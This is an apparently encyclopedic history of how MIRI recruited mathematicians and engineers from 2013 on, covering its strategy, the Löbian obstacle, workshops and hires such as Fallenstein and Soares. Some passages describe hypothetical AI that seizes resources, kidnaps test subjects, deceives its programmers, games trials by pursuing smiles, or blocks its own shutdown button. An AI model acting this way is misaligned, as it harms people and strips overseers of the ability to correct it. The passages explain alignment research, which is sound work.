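# How MIRI Recruited Researchers: Mathematicians, Engineers and the End of Research Hiring

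## What MIRI is and why it needed researchers

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tries to keep smarter-than-human artificial intelligence from causing human extinction. It was among the first organisations to hire people full time to work on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems, especially those smarter than people, pursue the aims their makers intend. Since 2023 it has put policy and public communication first. In its appeal to donors, MIRI (2025) described a communications team, a governance team, and a small amount of ongoing in-house alignment research.

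In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, MIRI researchers Soares and Fallenstein (2014) call a smarter-than-human system aligned if it reliably pursues beneficial goals. They observe that nearly any goal is easier to reach with more resources. Even without malice, a system with a slightly wrong goal would therefore have a reason to take resources that people use and to stop its operators from correcting it. The paper describes a hypothetical superintelligent system, given the task of curing cancer, that steals what it needs, ruins the biosphere with robotic laboratories and kidnaps test subjects. Its operators wanted a cure without anything bad happening, but they left the second part unsaid. The system might work out the unsaid part and still not care about it, just as people understand that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction and use contraceptives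 anyway.

### Founding and phases

Eliezer Yudkowsky, then twenty, founded MIRI with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000 under the name Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, on the wiki Timelines, gives the date as 27 July. According to MIRI's own history, its first goal was to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Yudkowsky assumed that a more intelligent mind would also be a more moral one. Between 2000 and 2003 he gave up that assumption, and the institute turned to the question of how to make such a mind safe, which he called the problem of Friendly AI.

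MIRI has also described its beginnings differently. In a short profile, MIRI (2014) gave Friendly AI as the founding premise, and according to Timelines, the institute's early tax filings listed its mission as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". The two versions are easier to reconcile because, for someone who expects goodness to come with intelligence, building a friendly AI and building a smart one quickly are much the same project.

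From about 2006 to 2012 the institute mostly built communities. Yudkowsky wrote a long series of blog posts on reasoning, and the online forum LessWrong grew out of them. The institute also ran an annual conference, the Singularity Summit. It sold the conference at the end of 2012, took its present name in January 2013 and from that year focused its research on mathematics. In 2017 it added an engineering-heavy programme, and it never published most of that work. Soares wrote in December 2020 that the programme had largely failed. MIRI's leaders spent 2021 and 2022 regrouping and looking for better plans, and in 2023 they turned to policy and communication.

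For a history of MIRI's hiring, 2013 is a more useful starting point than 2000. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that grew out of the charity evaluator GiveWell, examined MIRI at length in 2016, and its staff dated the institute's full-time technical research from 2013. They understood that MIRI had spent several years before then mainly writing about AI safety and trying to influence intellectuals. MIRI now describes technical research as its main focus from 2000 to about 2022, which simplifies the history somewhat.

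As early as April 2003, Yudkowsky told a mailing list that the institute needed "extremely bright programmers", and that he hoped to write a book on rationality to attract their attention. The book presumably became the blog posts. Timelines records that by 2009 the institute was calling LessWrong "a key venue for SIAI recruitment" (SIAI being its initials then), and that many participants in its visiting fellows programme had first come across the institute there. So the institute had interested readers some years before it had a research programme for them to work on.

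### Why MIRI did the research itself

The institute wanted its own research team, rather than paying universities to study the technical problem that worried it or trying to persuade companies to do so. *Building toward a Friendly AI team*, its 2012 plan, conceded that this might be the wrong approach. But it argued that the preparation would be useful either way, because the organisation would become larger and more effective and would attract capable people it could trust.

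Soares and Fallenstein gave a fuller argument two years later, when they explained how they had chosen their problems. They wanted problems that someone could make progress on immediately and that would help make AI systems aligned rather than merely powerful. They also wanted problems that few others were studying and that ordinary AI research might never get round to solving. So they left out program verification, which means proving that software meets its specification. They considered it crucial, but an active community was already working on it.

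Their remaining condition bears most directly on the need for human researchers. Soares and Fallenstein agreed that advanced AI systems may do much of the work of aligning their successors. But they thought it unsafe to hand the problem to a system that has reasons to deceive its programmers, and a system has such reasons until somebody has solved at least part of the alignment problem. So, in their view, people had to solve that part first rather than wait for AI to do it.

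The claim that few others were working on this holds up reasonably well. According to Open Philanthropy, MIRI was writing about the problem in depth as early as 2001, when very few others gave it much attention. In 2016, Open Philanthropy still saw few people or organisations working full time on risks from advanced AI. In a 2018 post for MIRI, Soares counted three other dedicated technical teams: the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, and the safety teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

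This work did not require a large staff. MIRI spent $1.65 million in 2015. Soares told Open Philanthropy that with $3–4 million a year and two years of reserves he would stop spending extra time on fundraising. That budget would pay for nine core researchers, four to eight supporting researchers, and staff for operations, fundraising and security. Any further money would fund prizes for solving open problems. Soares also had a reason to think a small group could be enough. In the 2018 post, he wrote that, in his reading of the history of science, fundamental confusions often clear up first within small communities, and the new concepts spread fast once they are coherent.

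Open Philanthropy's staff and technical advisers had a different intuition. They thought safety research was most promising when it happened close to cutting-edge work on AI capabilities, which would favour the big laboratories over a separate institute. They did not think MIRI was taking researchers away from such laboratories, so they counted its hiring as an addition to the field. Much of the disagreement is about how far the safety of a future system depends on the details of its construction. Soares and Fallenstein were looking for problems that almost any sufficiently advanced system would face, whether engineers built it in ten years or in a hundred. A handful of theorists in Berkeley can usefully start early if there are enough such problems and they matter enough. But if most of the difficulty lies in the particular methods that engineers end up using, the theorists would be better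 placed at the laboratories.

### Agent Foundations and deconfusion

MIRI used the name Agent Foundations for both its mathematical programme on how an ideal reasoner should act, predict and trust its successors, and the team that worked on it. An agent here is anything that takes in information and acts on it to pursue a goal. The programme's web page, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, describes the aim as developing basic concepts and theory that engineers could use later.

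Soares and Fallenstein explain the idea through chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play the game, because a machine proceeds by necessary steps and no move in chess follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal solution, which was to lay out the tree of all possible moves and replies and work backwards from the ends. No computer can build the full tree, but programmers need the idea of it to judge practical shortcuts, which approximate searching it. Soares and Fallenstein wanted to do for general intelligence what Shannon had done for chess.

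The questions they posed are similarly abstract. How should a reasoner assign a probability to a mathematical statement it has no time to prove? How can a system reason reliably about a more intelligent one? What preferences would make an agent shut down when someone presses a button, without giving it a motive to press the button itself or to keep people from pressing it?

MIRI calls the purpose of this work deconfusion. In the 2018 post for MIRI, Soares explained it as making people able to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". His example is infinity. Eight plus infinity is still infinity, so subtracting infinity from both sides seems to show that eight equals zero. Soares was confused about this at ten, and he points out that the best mathematicians of 1700 were too. By twenty he no longer was, because he had learned concepts worked out by later mathematicians,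 above all Georg Cantor.

An endless row of numbered chairs, with a person on each, illustrates the concepts. If eight newcomers arrive, everyone can move along eight places to free the first eight chairs, so adding eight to an endless crowd makes it no larger. If everyone then leaves, nobody remains, but if everyone leaves except the people on the first eight chairs, eight remain. Endlessly many people leave in both cases, so "infinity minus infinity" has no single answer, and the step that seemed to make eight equal nothing was invalid. Soares's point is that he did not have to be as good a mathematician as Cantor to see this, because others can use a result once somebody has done the hard thinking.

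He applied the same standard to MIRI's own results. Logical induction, which MIRI's researchers found in 2016, is a theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements. Soares admitted that machine-learning researchers had no use for it, and he did not expect them to. He was excited because a few years earlier nobody at MIRI could have written down any such theory. This standard of success is coherent but hard for outsiders to apply. Soares granted that people had to judge the progress mostly through abstract arguments, with only weak support from working demonstrations. Anna Salamon, a member of MIRI's board, said in the same post that without the concept of deconfusion its efforts would strike her "as mostly inane".

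### The people who did the hiring

Luke Muehlhauser arrived as an intern in April 2011 and became executive director that November. He oversaw the name change and the turn to mathematics. In a *conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), published by Open Philanthropy, Yudkowsky named him as one of three people organising the workshops, and Muehlhauser added that their work included reaching out to technical people who might want to attend. He left in June 2015 for the Open Philanthropy Project. According to MIRI's *AI and Effective Altruism* (2015), he went there to look into nutrition science and other possible areas for giving.

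Nate Soares succeeded him at the start of June 2015. Soares had been a software engineer at Google and was, according to MIRI's *Our Team*, the main author of most of the Agent Foundations agenda. He ran MIRI through the years of its fastest research hiring. He became its president in 2023 and still held that post when Gioino (2026) profiled him for Fortune in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*.

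Yudkowsky attracted people mainly through his writing, and he had a large say in what they worked on. MIRI made him chair of its board in 2023 because, it said, his views already strongly influenced its strategy. Malo Bourgon became chief executive in the same reshuffle. Bourgon had joined in 2012, soon after a master's degree in engineering, and had for years handled much of the institute's day-to-day running, including organising the early workshops.

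Buck Shlegeris and Salamon were also important to the later recruiting. Shlegeris, a computer scientist at MIRI, interviewed applicants and judged which programmers were good enough to invite to its workshops. Salamon was president of the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that taught reasoning skills and had received substantial early support from MIRI. Salamon helped lead the recruiting events that CFAR ran jointly with MIRI. MIRI's *Team* page still listed Salamon as a director in 2026.

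Soares and Yudkowsky had thought up much of the research they were hiring for, so they judged candidates against their own research taste, their sense of which problems and approaches are worth pursuing. Soares wrote in 2018 that MIRI used to require an extremely close match. The subject also fell between academic fields, so there was no obvious department to recruit from. It was unclear what skills such new work required, where to find people who had them, and whether they would leave what they were doing to join a small charity. There were also the questions of how to test candidates without a finished product to compare their work with, and what should happen to the programme and its recruits if the research failed.

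## Choosing mathematicians and logicians

Over the first three months of 2013, MIRI's staff spent dozens of hours planning and consulted more than twenty outside advisers. In a post on its strategy for the year, MIRI (2013) announced that it would put less effort into public outreach and that its research would now be mainly the mathematics of Friendly AI. Until then it had divided its research between explaining the risks of AI to newcomers, studying strategy (how the technology might develop and what anyone could usefully do about it) and working on Friendly AI. It now planned to spend little on explaining the risks and a minority of its research budget on strategy.

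### Why mathematics

MIRI could give up outreach without losing much because others had taken it up. Research centres at Oxford and Cambridge were telling the public about AI risk, and they had prestige that a small charity could not match. Explanatory writing also looked less urgent because the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom was finishing a book on superintelligence.

Strategic research was harder to cut. MIRI still valued good work of this kind highly but found it difficult to buy, because few people had both the knowledge and the analytic ability to do it. Newcomers struggled to catch up because most of the existing analysis had not been written up clearly. Staff researcher Carl Shulman kept working on strategy for nearly all of 2013.

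MIRI already had some problems that mathematicians could work on. It sorted the open questions about Friendly AI into mathematics problems, which could be stated precisely, and philosophy problems, which nobody yet knew how to state clearly. One philosophy problem was how to work out what people would value after long reflection. MIRI hoped that such questions would become mathematics in time, as the question of what information is did when Claude Shannon defined it in 1948.

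MIRI also expected mathematics to win academic attention faster. Readers of an argument about strategy have to accept several disputed assumptions about AI, whereas a mathematician with the right background can understand a precise problem quickly and may enjoy working on it without sharing any of MIRI's worries. MIRI's evidence was a single episode. In November 2012 four people at a workshop, among them Paul Christiano of UC Berkeley, found a partial way round Alfred Tarski's classic theorem that a rich enough formal language cannot define truth for its own sentences. According to *Greetings from The Executive Director* (Muehlhauser, 2013), the Fields Medalist Timothy Gowers and several other professional mathematicians had seen and commented on a draft of the result within hours. This is good evidence that mathematicians would look at MIRI's work, but it doesn't show that any of them would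 leave a university to do it.

Muehlhauser gave a further reason in the October 2013 conversation that Open Philanthropy published. He expected some strategic insights to come only from doing the technical research. For example, an AI with almost the right values might be worse than one indifferent to people. He wanted to know how such near misses were distributed around a good design and how much extra work it would take to get past them. He did not expect to find out "from a philosopher's chair". He also thought that technical work attracted cleverer people than strategy, and that he could then interest them in strategy. He was already inviting workshop participants to a reading group on the draft of Bostrom's book.

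Yudkowsky reasoned more simply that, since civilisation was not dealing with the problem and he did not expect that to change, MIRI should gather people who could work on the theory and find the money to pay them.

### The Löbian obstacle

The problem MIRI most often showed mathematicians was the Löbian obstacle. Qiaochu Yuan, a visiting researcher from UC Berkeley, explained it to about fifty guests at the April 2013 party celebrating the institute's new direction.

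The problem is how an AI that can build its own replacement can get some assurance that its descendants will keep its goal. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* calls an agent "tiling" if it makes similar or slightly better versions of itself, which then do the same.

Suppose the agent is as careful as possible and acts only when it has proved that an action serves its goal. It writes its proofs in a formal system T, a fixed set of axioms and rules that is strong enough for arithmetic. T can describe its own proofs, because a proof is a finite string of symbols and a number can encode it. Write □P for the statement "T proves P". It would be convenient if T could always prove □P → P, meaning that if T proves P, then P is true. The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that it cannot:

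> If T proves □P → P, then T proves P.

In other words, T can vouch for its own proofs of P only if it can already prove P outright.

The theorem follows quickly from Gödel's result that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves □P → P, and add "P is false" to T as a new axiom. The enlarged system can then prove that T does not prove P. T does not prove P exactly when adding "P is false" to T creates no contradiction, so the enlarged system has proved its own consistency. By Gödel's result it must be inconsistent, which means T already proves P.

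An agent, A, whose goal is to keep a dam from overflowing might consider building a faster agent, B, that would use the same system T and the same rule of acting only on proof.

1. Under its own rule, A may build B only after proving that B will keep the dam safe.
2. B will meet situations that A has not foreseen, so A cannot check B's actions one at a time. It has to reason about them in general.
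3. A knows B's rule. If B takes some action, then B has found a proof in T that the action is safe. A can therefore establish that T proves the action safe.
4. A needs to know that the action *is* safe. To get there it needs the step from "T proves the action safe" to "the action is safe".
5. By Löb's theorem, T supplies that step only for actions that T can already prove safe without any mention of B. A is back to checking every action itself, which B was supposed to spare it.

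A cannot escape by adopting the missing step as an axiom for every statement, because Löb's theorem would then let the system prove false statements such as "0 = 1". If A instead reasoned in a stronger system that adds trust in T, it could approve a successor that used T. But that successor could approve only a descendant that used something weaker than T. Each generation would have to reason in a weaker system than its parent, even though the AI is supposed to be improving itself.

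Provability and self-reference are central topics in mathematical logic, which explains the interest in logicians. However, the obstacle arises only when the agent insists on proof. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) recounts Stuart Armstrong's 2013 observation that it does not apply to agents that reason in probabilities. The paper also sketches basic conditions under which such agents do preserve their properties.

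In the October conversation, Yudkowsky said that a mature theory might avoid the obstacle altogether, and that the obstacle might have a simple solution nobody had thought of. He never claimed that it stood in the way of building AI. Jacob Steinhardt, a sympathetic listener and a graduate student in computer science at Stanford, had heard him explain several times that the obstacle was not a big one, but had still taken him to mean that it was a small obstacle every AI project would meet. Yudkowsky valued the obstacle because it was "crisp and mathy, and people can work on it". MIRI had found it extremely hard to separate out any part of the larger problem that outsiders could take up. Yudkowsky also thought mathematical logic was a terrible fit for describing the world around an AI. MIRI therefore wanted logicians partly because logic was the field in which it could write a problem down.

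### The kind of person MIRI wanted

Yudkowsky had wanted programmers in 2003, but MIRI now asked its supporters to send it "smart, productive mathematicians with the right kind of background". It invited them to workshops and visiting fellowships, and possibly to jobs. It didn't promise jobs, partly because money was short and partly because a small workshop cost only about $5,000. Several workshops with different people would teach MIRI more about how to produce the research than hiring one person would.

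The experience soon changed MIRI's idea of the right person. In a January 2014 conversation with Steinhardt, which MIRI (2014) published in summary, Muehlhauser said it mattered a great deal whether researchers asked how an AI would use a result or merely found the logic interesting. He said someone thinking of a mathematics journal could work all day on questions very close to MIRI's and produce nothing of value for Friendly AI. By far the most new progress had come from people who had the AI in mind throughout, so he was "still left with the problem of getting people to care."

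This undercut one of the main arguments for choosing mathematics. In 2013 MIRI had counted it as an advantage that mathematicians could enjoy the problems without caring about AI risk. That may still have helped win academic attention, but it did not help much with hiring.

Yudkowsky also looked for people who tried to find flaws in their own ideas, as cryptographers do when they invent a scheme and then try to break it. He complained that people who proposed designs for a Friendly AI hardly ever asked how their designs would fail. He could not describe the skill precisely enough to set exercises in it, but he thought others could acquire it, and that Benja Fallenstein, who had been working on his problems for many weeks, might be doing so. Steinhardt's less flattering interpretation was that Yudkowsky judged people's ability by how far they agreed with things he regarded as settled. He suggested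 that, for at least the first hundred hours, MIRI should ignore the quality of a newcomer's proposals and look at more general skills.

MIRI later noticed that its best contributors had also read Yudkowsky's blog posts on reasoning, and thought the posts had helped them do the research. But the posts had also brought many people to MIRI, so readers would be over-represented among the contributors even if the posts taught them nothing useful.

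### Whether mathematicians had the right skills

The October conversation took place because Holden Karnofsky, co-head of GiveWell, had noticed that he and two friends, Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, often called MIRI's strategy bad. Amodei was then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford and later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. The three met Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser on 27 October 2013. MIRI (2014) later published a list of their disagreements, which Steinhardt had drafted and Yudkowsky had amended until everyone accepted it.

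Steinhardt doubted that mathematicians had the best skills for the job. He thought logical methods were unlikely to scale to human-level AI, and that statistical methods could be very robust. Yudkowsky replied that a statistical guarantee covers only conditions like those of the test. If a thousand draws from a barrel had gone well, he would trust the next draw from the same barrel, but a system that becomes far more intelligent is no longer drawing from that barrel. His example was an AI that has a perfect record of making people happy over ten thousand trials but has really been pursuing smiles. Once it has the power to produce smiling faces directly, it fills the world with them.

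Steinhardt and Amodei found this implausible. They thought an AI with too crude a picture of the world to tell a smile from happiness would break down long before it became powerful. Yudkowsky answered that the AI would know the difference, and that the programmers would be mistaken about its goal because they had only observed its behaviour. He agreed that the world was too uncertain for proofs, but he wanted them for the AI's reasoning, especially the part that rewrites the AI itself.

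This disagreement largely determines whom one should hire. If tests on a weaker system are poor evidence about a stronger one, guarantees of another kind are needed, and logicians are sensible people to look for them. If the tests carry over reasonably well, it makes more sense to hire statisticians and machine-learning researchers. The systems that companies later built learn statistically, as Steinhardt expected, but this does not settle the argument about tests, because Yudkowsky's worry applies to learned systems too.

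The participants also disagreed about how much MIRI had to do before outsiders could help. Steinhardt and Amodei thought a description in plain English would be enough, because academics are trained to turn such descriptions into formal problems. Yudkowsky expected to have to solve 50 to 80 per cent of a problem before he could give it to anyone.

Yudkowsky posed Steinhardt the problem of building an AI that lets people switch it off. Steinhardt proposed a program that checks an input at regular intervals and halts when it reads a one. Yudkowsky objected that this was a property of the machine, not of the mind running on it, which could put a hand in front of the button. After several more attempts, Steinhardt said he understood the problem but thought other problems it depended on should come first. The exchange gives Yudkowsky some support, since a capable computer scientist needed a long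 time to grasp the problem in English. But once Steinhardt understood it, a disagreement about what mattered kept him from working on it, and a more precise statement would not have changed that.

Steinhardt raised the point again in January. He did not expect decision theory, one of MIRI's main subjects, to be relevant to AI safety, so he could not tell AI researchers that it was. He advised MIRI to talk about making increasingly autonomous systems trustworthy and to show researchers a specific next problem. He thought many would find that worthwhile without accepting any of MIRI's more unusual views. Muehlhauser was sympathetic. He thought program synthesis, the automatic construction of programs that meet a specification, might be even more useful than decision theory. But he doubted that Steinhardt's approach would lead researchers to the problems Yudkowsky cared about. So MIRI's director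 was less sure than its founder about which specialists the institute needed.

### A small team or a whole field

Karnofsky's main objection was that Friendly AI was too hard for a team Yudkowsky had trained himself. He thought it had to become a field like string theory, with many brilliant academics working independently. In his view, these academics lacked only the habit of choosing problems for their importance. If MIRI could interest them in Friendly AI for some other reason, he expected them to develop the self-criticism that Yudkowsky found lacking, as researchers in established fields do. Amodei added that Yudkowsky's argument was circular, because all his evidence for unusual skill came from Friendly AI, which almost nobody else had studied seriously.

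Yudkowsky said he had no firm theory of why others made so little progress. He reported what he saw and assumed it would continue. He would have liked a large field, but he could not picture a world in which everyone knew how to build a safe AI without anyone having learned how to build an unsafe one five years earlier. Karnofsky thought governments and scientists had held back dangerous technologies before. The dispute puzzled Muehlhauser, who saw much of his own work as engaging academics. He thought the real disagreements were about which academics to approach and how much of the work was safe to publish.

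Wei Dai, a LessWrong writer who had independently reached some of Yudkowsky's ideas about decision theory, raised a different objection to the small team. Wei Dai's *Outside Views and MIRI's FAI Endgame* (2013) argues that hardly any major problem in the history of philosophy has been settled to general satisfaction. The design of a Friendly AI would contain many philosophical assumptions, some of which might govern the future permanently, and Wei Dai doubted that a team could ever be confident enough that all of them were right. Wei Dai was less afraid that MIRI would fail than that it would reach wrong answers and believe them correct.

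Yudkowsky replied that hard philosophical problems have answers of a page or less once the confusion has gone. He thought philosophers' failure to agree was weak evidence about his own chances, because he worked differently. Christiano instead rejected the premise, arguing that there are usually many ways to reach a goal and that a good outcome probably did not require settling the deep questions first. People could aim for machines that left them in control and able to keep thinking.

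Christiano's position makes a broad field look attractive, but Wei Dai did not want one. He thought that some researchers, who have short horizons or values that are easy to write into a machine, would use the published results before the safety work was complete. He also thought that drawing mathematicians into the subject would bring powerful AI closer. Christiano would tentatively welcome a measure that brought serious safety work forward by twice as much as it brought AI forward, and he saw a clear gain at ten times as much. He understood Wei Dai to reject such a measure at any ratio.

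One commenter defended MIRI's programme because it kept open the options of a small team and a large academic effort. Workshops and published problems would help the academic effort and also enlarge the pool from which a small team could later hire. Wei Dai answered that keeping options open was no defence if the programme was doing harm in the meantime. His reply is fair if one accepts that the mathematics would speed up AI, but the commenter thought that work on how an AI keeps its goals stable had little to do with making it more capable.

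In the discussion *How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?*, Yudkowsky gave his basic case for starting with a few people. One more pull on a rope adds little when many people are already pulling, he argued, but "this is not a well-tugged rope!" He also thought that much of the research had to happen in sequence, so an early start mattered. One of MIRI's research fellows doubted high estimates of MIRI's importance. The fellow argued that if a small group could solve the problem in a few decades, a large part of the AI community could do it much faster once it took the danger seriously, which was more likely as powerful AI came closer. The fellow still thought MIRI worth funding, since even a small contribution to so large a cause could be valuable.

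In 2013 Christiano wrote that too few people had both the specialised skills and the willingness to research which efforts to protect the long-term future deserved money. He doubted that more money would help much without new ways of recruiting, such as paying market wages to people who did not share the cause. His point applies to MIRI's mathematics as well, but Muehlhauser disagreed with him. He said that with more money MIRI could run more workshops and hire able and willing Friendly AI researchers without paying market wages.

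### The 2014 plan to reach them

By the middle of 2014 Muehlhauser thought the new direction had proved worthwhile and that MIRI should grow. *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014) ranks recruiting just behind producing research, with fundraising to pay for both. The fundraising target for the year was $1.7 million. MIRI had already made its job offer to researchers more competitive. It was also talking to staff at UC Berkeley about ways for people to work closely with MIRI from inside a leading university, so that they would not have to choose between the two.

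To reach people it didn't know, MIRI considered placing notices in *Notices of the AMS*, which mathematicians read widely, and *Communications of the ACM*, its counterpart for computer scientists. It also considered cash prizes, for example for a certain kind of solution to the Löbian obstacle. Both of the researchers MIRI hired in 2014 had come through workshops, but most newcomers had struggled to contribute there and needed better teaching and more time with the problems. To prepare them, MIRI planned an overview of its research agenda, a series of tutorials in different cities and a book of Yudkowsky's blog posts. It also planned to keep funding workshops that local groups organised.

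Most of these steps would help build the wider field that Karnofsky wanted. But Muehlhauser wrote that MIRI would choose recruiting over field-building where the trade-off between them was steep. He argued that Friendly AI research went best as a full-time career with few distractions, and that MIRI was the only place offering one at the time.

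## Finding and testing candidates through workshops and summer fellowships

Hardly anyone had published on the problems MIRI wanted solved, so it could learn little from a candidate's publications. From 2013 it instead invited people to work on open problems for a few days or weeks, watched who contributed, invited some back and eventually offered a few of them jobs. In MIRI's *2013 in Review*, Muehlhauser wrote that the workshops were also meant to introduce more researchers to Friendly AI and to make progress on the problems themselves.

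In the October 2013 conversation that Open Philanthropy published, Karnofsky said it sounded to him as if MIRI was trying to do useful work and attract the right community at the same time. "I guess so," Yudkowsky answered. He said he had never had much hope of approaching some unknown AI project thirty years later with a set of results that would make its system safe. If he was right, the theorems were worth little without people who understood them, and finding those people was a large part of the work's purpose.

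### The workshops of 2013

In one week in November 2012, four people found a partial way around Tarski's theorem. MIRI used that week as the model for a larger workshop in April 2013, when it brought twelve people to Berkeley for three weeks to attack as many problems as they could. The aim was to learn quickly which problems were tractable and which researchers were likely to contribute later. Only five of the twelve could stay the whole time.

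The group made the most progress on three subjects. It improved the November result about truth and an idea of Fallenstein's called parametric polymorphism, which partly gets around the Löbian obstacle. It also extended work by Patrick LaVictoire, then at the University of Wisconsin, on how programs can cooperate.

LaVictoire's subject was the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, although both would do better if both cooperated. Suppose the players are programs that can read each other's code, and one of them follows the rule "cooperate if I can prove that my opponent will cooperate with me, and otherwise betray". When this program meets a copy of itself, each copy's choice depends on the other's. Write P for "the two copies cooperate". If a proof of P exists, both copies will find it and cooperate, so P is true.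 The formal system T in which the copies look for proofs can express this reasoning, so T proves □P → P, meaning that if P is provable, then P is true. By Löb's theorem, the same theorem that stops a careful AI from approving its successor, T then proves P, so both copies find the proof and cooperate. A program that always betrays cannot exploit the rule, because there is no proof that it will cooperate, and so it is betrayed in return.

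Muehlhauser reported that MIRI had also learned a great deal about the participants. It decided to hold more workshops, with fewer people and narrower subjects. Eight people came for a week in July and made less progress per day than the April group. Their main result was discouraging. A method that learns mathematical facts from examples, and in the long run becomes certain of every true statement of the form "every number passes this test", can end up giving a probability of zero to true statements of a more complicated form, such as "for every number there is a larger one that passes this test".

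Eleven people spent a week on decision theory in September, and Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute hosted another eleven there in November. MIRI also invited people who did not agree with it. The attendance lists in MIRI's *Research Workshops* include Steinhardt for April and Wei Dai for September.

Thirteen people came to the last workshop of the year, in Berkeley in December. Fallenstein's *Results from MIRI's December workshop* (2013) explains that results from earlier workshops had taken a long time to appear even as drafts, so the December group set aside time during the workshop and in the days after it for quick, rough write-ups. The group produced seven short reports. MIRI credited three to Fallenstein and one each to Soares, Yudkowsky, Nisan Stiennon of Stanford and Jeremy Hahn of Harvard. Yudkowsky's report described an AI that trusts its successors too readily and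 can therefore put off a task forever, since each generation is satisfied that a later one will do it. Fallenstein found that one version of parametric polymorphism still lost mathematical strength from generation to generation. Soares described a somewhat makeshift system that avoids the loss in *Fallenstein's Monster*. The reports also helped with recruiting by giving MIRI signed samples of work from several participants within days of their arrival.

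Each workshop opened with a day or two of tutorials. Over the year, 35 different researchers took part, not counting seven who came only for the first day. Fifteen of the 35 had doctorates, nine of them in mathematics. Three held faculty posts, and three were women. When MIRI asked newcomers how happy they were to have come, the median answer was 8.5 out of 10.

Muehlhauser was less satisfied. Almost all the participants were under thirty and had published little. He wanted more experienced people, who would know related results and productive ways of working, and would be better at getting papers through peer review. The workshops had also led to less independent work on Friendly AI than he had hoped. The leading researchers he wanted as collaborators most often complained that MIRI's work was not formal enough, or that it took more effort to understand than they were willing to make.

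MIRI opened an application form for workshops in June 2013. By the end of the year it had received 227 applications, excluding spam and people who plainly could not do mathematical research, and was still processing 47 of them. It judged 60 applicants promising, and 23 of those attended a workshop that year. MIRI had previously had little or no contact with about half of the 23. The attendance lists also include 23 names that first appear after April, which suggests that MIRI had nearly every newcomer fill out the form, including people it already knew.

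Sifting applications and organising events required staff. At the end of 2013 MIRI had four people in operations and one full-time researcher, Yudkowsky. Muehlhauser defended the ratio, arguing that good operations staff were easier to find than Friendly AI researchers, so researchers should spend their time on research.

### Fallenstein and Soares

Benja Fallenstein, then at the University of Bristol, attended four of the five workshops in 2013, all but the one on decision theory. By the end of the year, MIRI had seen Fallenstein work for at least three weeks and possibly six. In the March 2014 hiring announcement, Muehlhauser credited Fallenstein with contributing to several new results, including the one on cooperating programs.

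MIRI recruited Soares after one workshop, in December 2013. He was working at Google in Seattle and lacked the necessary mathematics when he first became interested, so he worked through much of MIRI's recommended course list before attending. Muehlhauser thought Soares could not have come that year without those textbooks. MIRI first invited him to become a research associate, which then usually meant unpaid work alongside another job. Soares stayed at Google and gave MIRI part of his salary. He wrote that he should certainly not be at the top of the list for a paid position, because others were just as driven and knew far more.

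MIRI still hired Soares, though it had observed him for only a week, compared with several weeks for Fallenstein. His preparation was also evidence, since few people teach themselves that much logic while working full-time. According to Muehlhauser, Soares had shown that he could contribute in a variety of ways, "including writing". His writing mattered because MIRI had spent about two months of researchers' time writing its paper on the Löbian obstacle, and had then tried to get other people to do the explaining. A researcher who could both work on the problems and explain them addressed the complaint Muehlhauser kept hearing.

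Muehlhauser announced both appointments at a party for local supporters and told them they could mark the date as the day "MIRI starts building its Friendly AI team". Neither recruit was there, because Fallenstein was still in Britain and Soares was in Seattle. In his newsletter that month Muehlhauser counted four new researchers, but two would do other work, with Robby Bensinger describing open problems part time and Katja Grace studying forecasting.

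### The course list and the research guide

Louie Helm, MIRI's deputy director, had drawn up the list that Soares used. Helm's *Course recommendations for Friendliness researchers* (2013) covers 22 subjects, including discrete mathematics, linear algebra, computability, machine learning, model theory and category theory. It lists matching courses at four leading universities, online courses and textbooks. Helm also recommended works on rationality and global catastrophe, and Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel, for general reading.

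Readers could also use the list to test themselves. Helm wrote that MIRI rarely heard from anyone who knew most of the material, and he asked anyone who did to get in touch. About a dozen people had contacted MIRI about the courses by the end of 2013. Muehlhauser believed that many more had followed the advice without writing to MIRI, since the page had drawn more visitors than the donations page.

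In November 2014 Soares replaced the list with his *MIRI research guide*, which covered only what a newcomer needed to understand MIRI's current research. The guide dropped machine learning, algorithms and functional programming, and kept logic, probability and provability. It also described perhaps the shortest path to a research job at MIRI, which was to study the material, go a few times to the nearest MIRIx group (a local workshop that MIRI paid for), then attend a workshop or two and show an ability to contribute. Soares wrote for people who were "already extending us significant charity" and did not try to persuade them that the problems were important.

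The guide at first included no AI textbook, and a programmer who was trying to build a general AI at home objected at length. The programmer argued that a theory of safety is useless if it depends on assumptions that real programs have to break, and that MIRI should study practical designs and abstract theory at the same time because a search goes fastest when it runs from both ends. Soares answered that MIRI was still trying to define formally what a friendly AI would be, not searching for a design, and that knowing current AI methods was helpful but unnecessary for this work. He expected this to change eventually.

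Another, more sympathetic commenter imagined that practical AI research might one day show MIRI's whole framework for decision-making to be flawed, and that researchers who had ignored the practical work could have wasted years. Soares agreed that other approaches would need more knowledge of AI, but said that MIRI had only three researchers and could not try everything. He did put the standard textbook back, near the bottom.

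The objection has some merit as a point about recruiting, even if Soares was right about the research. The guide gave a reader who knew machine learning well but little logic no reason to think MIRI wanted them. But MIRI never held candidates strictly to the reading list. One researcher who joined in 2015 later admitted to having read almost none of the books, and advised people to talk to someone at MIRI before spending two years on mathematics in the hope of a job. The list was most useful to people like Soares, who came from outside the field and had no supervisor to tell them what to learn.

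### MIRIx

The MIRIx groups on Soares's path began independently of MIRI. Scott Garrabrant, then at the University of California, Los Angeles, and a few others wanted to run events like MIRI's, and first called them mini MIRI workshops. MIRI asked them to stop using that name because people would think it was running the events, and suggested "MIRIx", by analogy with the independently organised TEDx talks.

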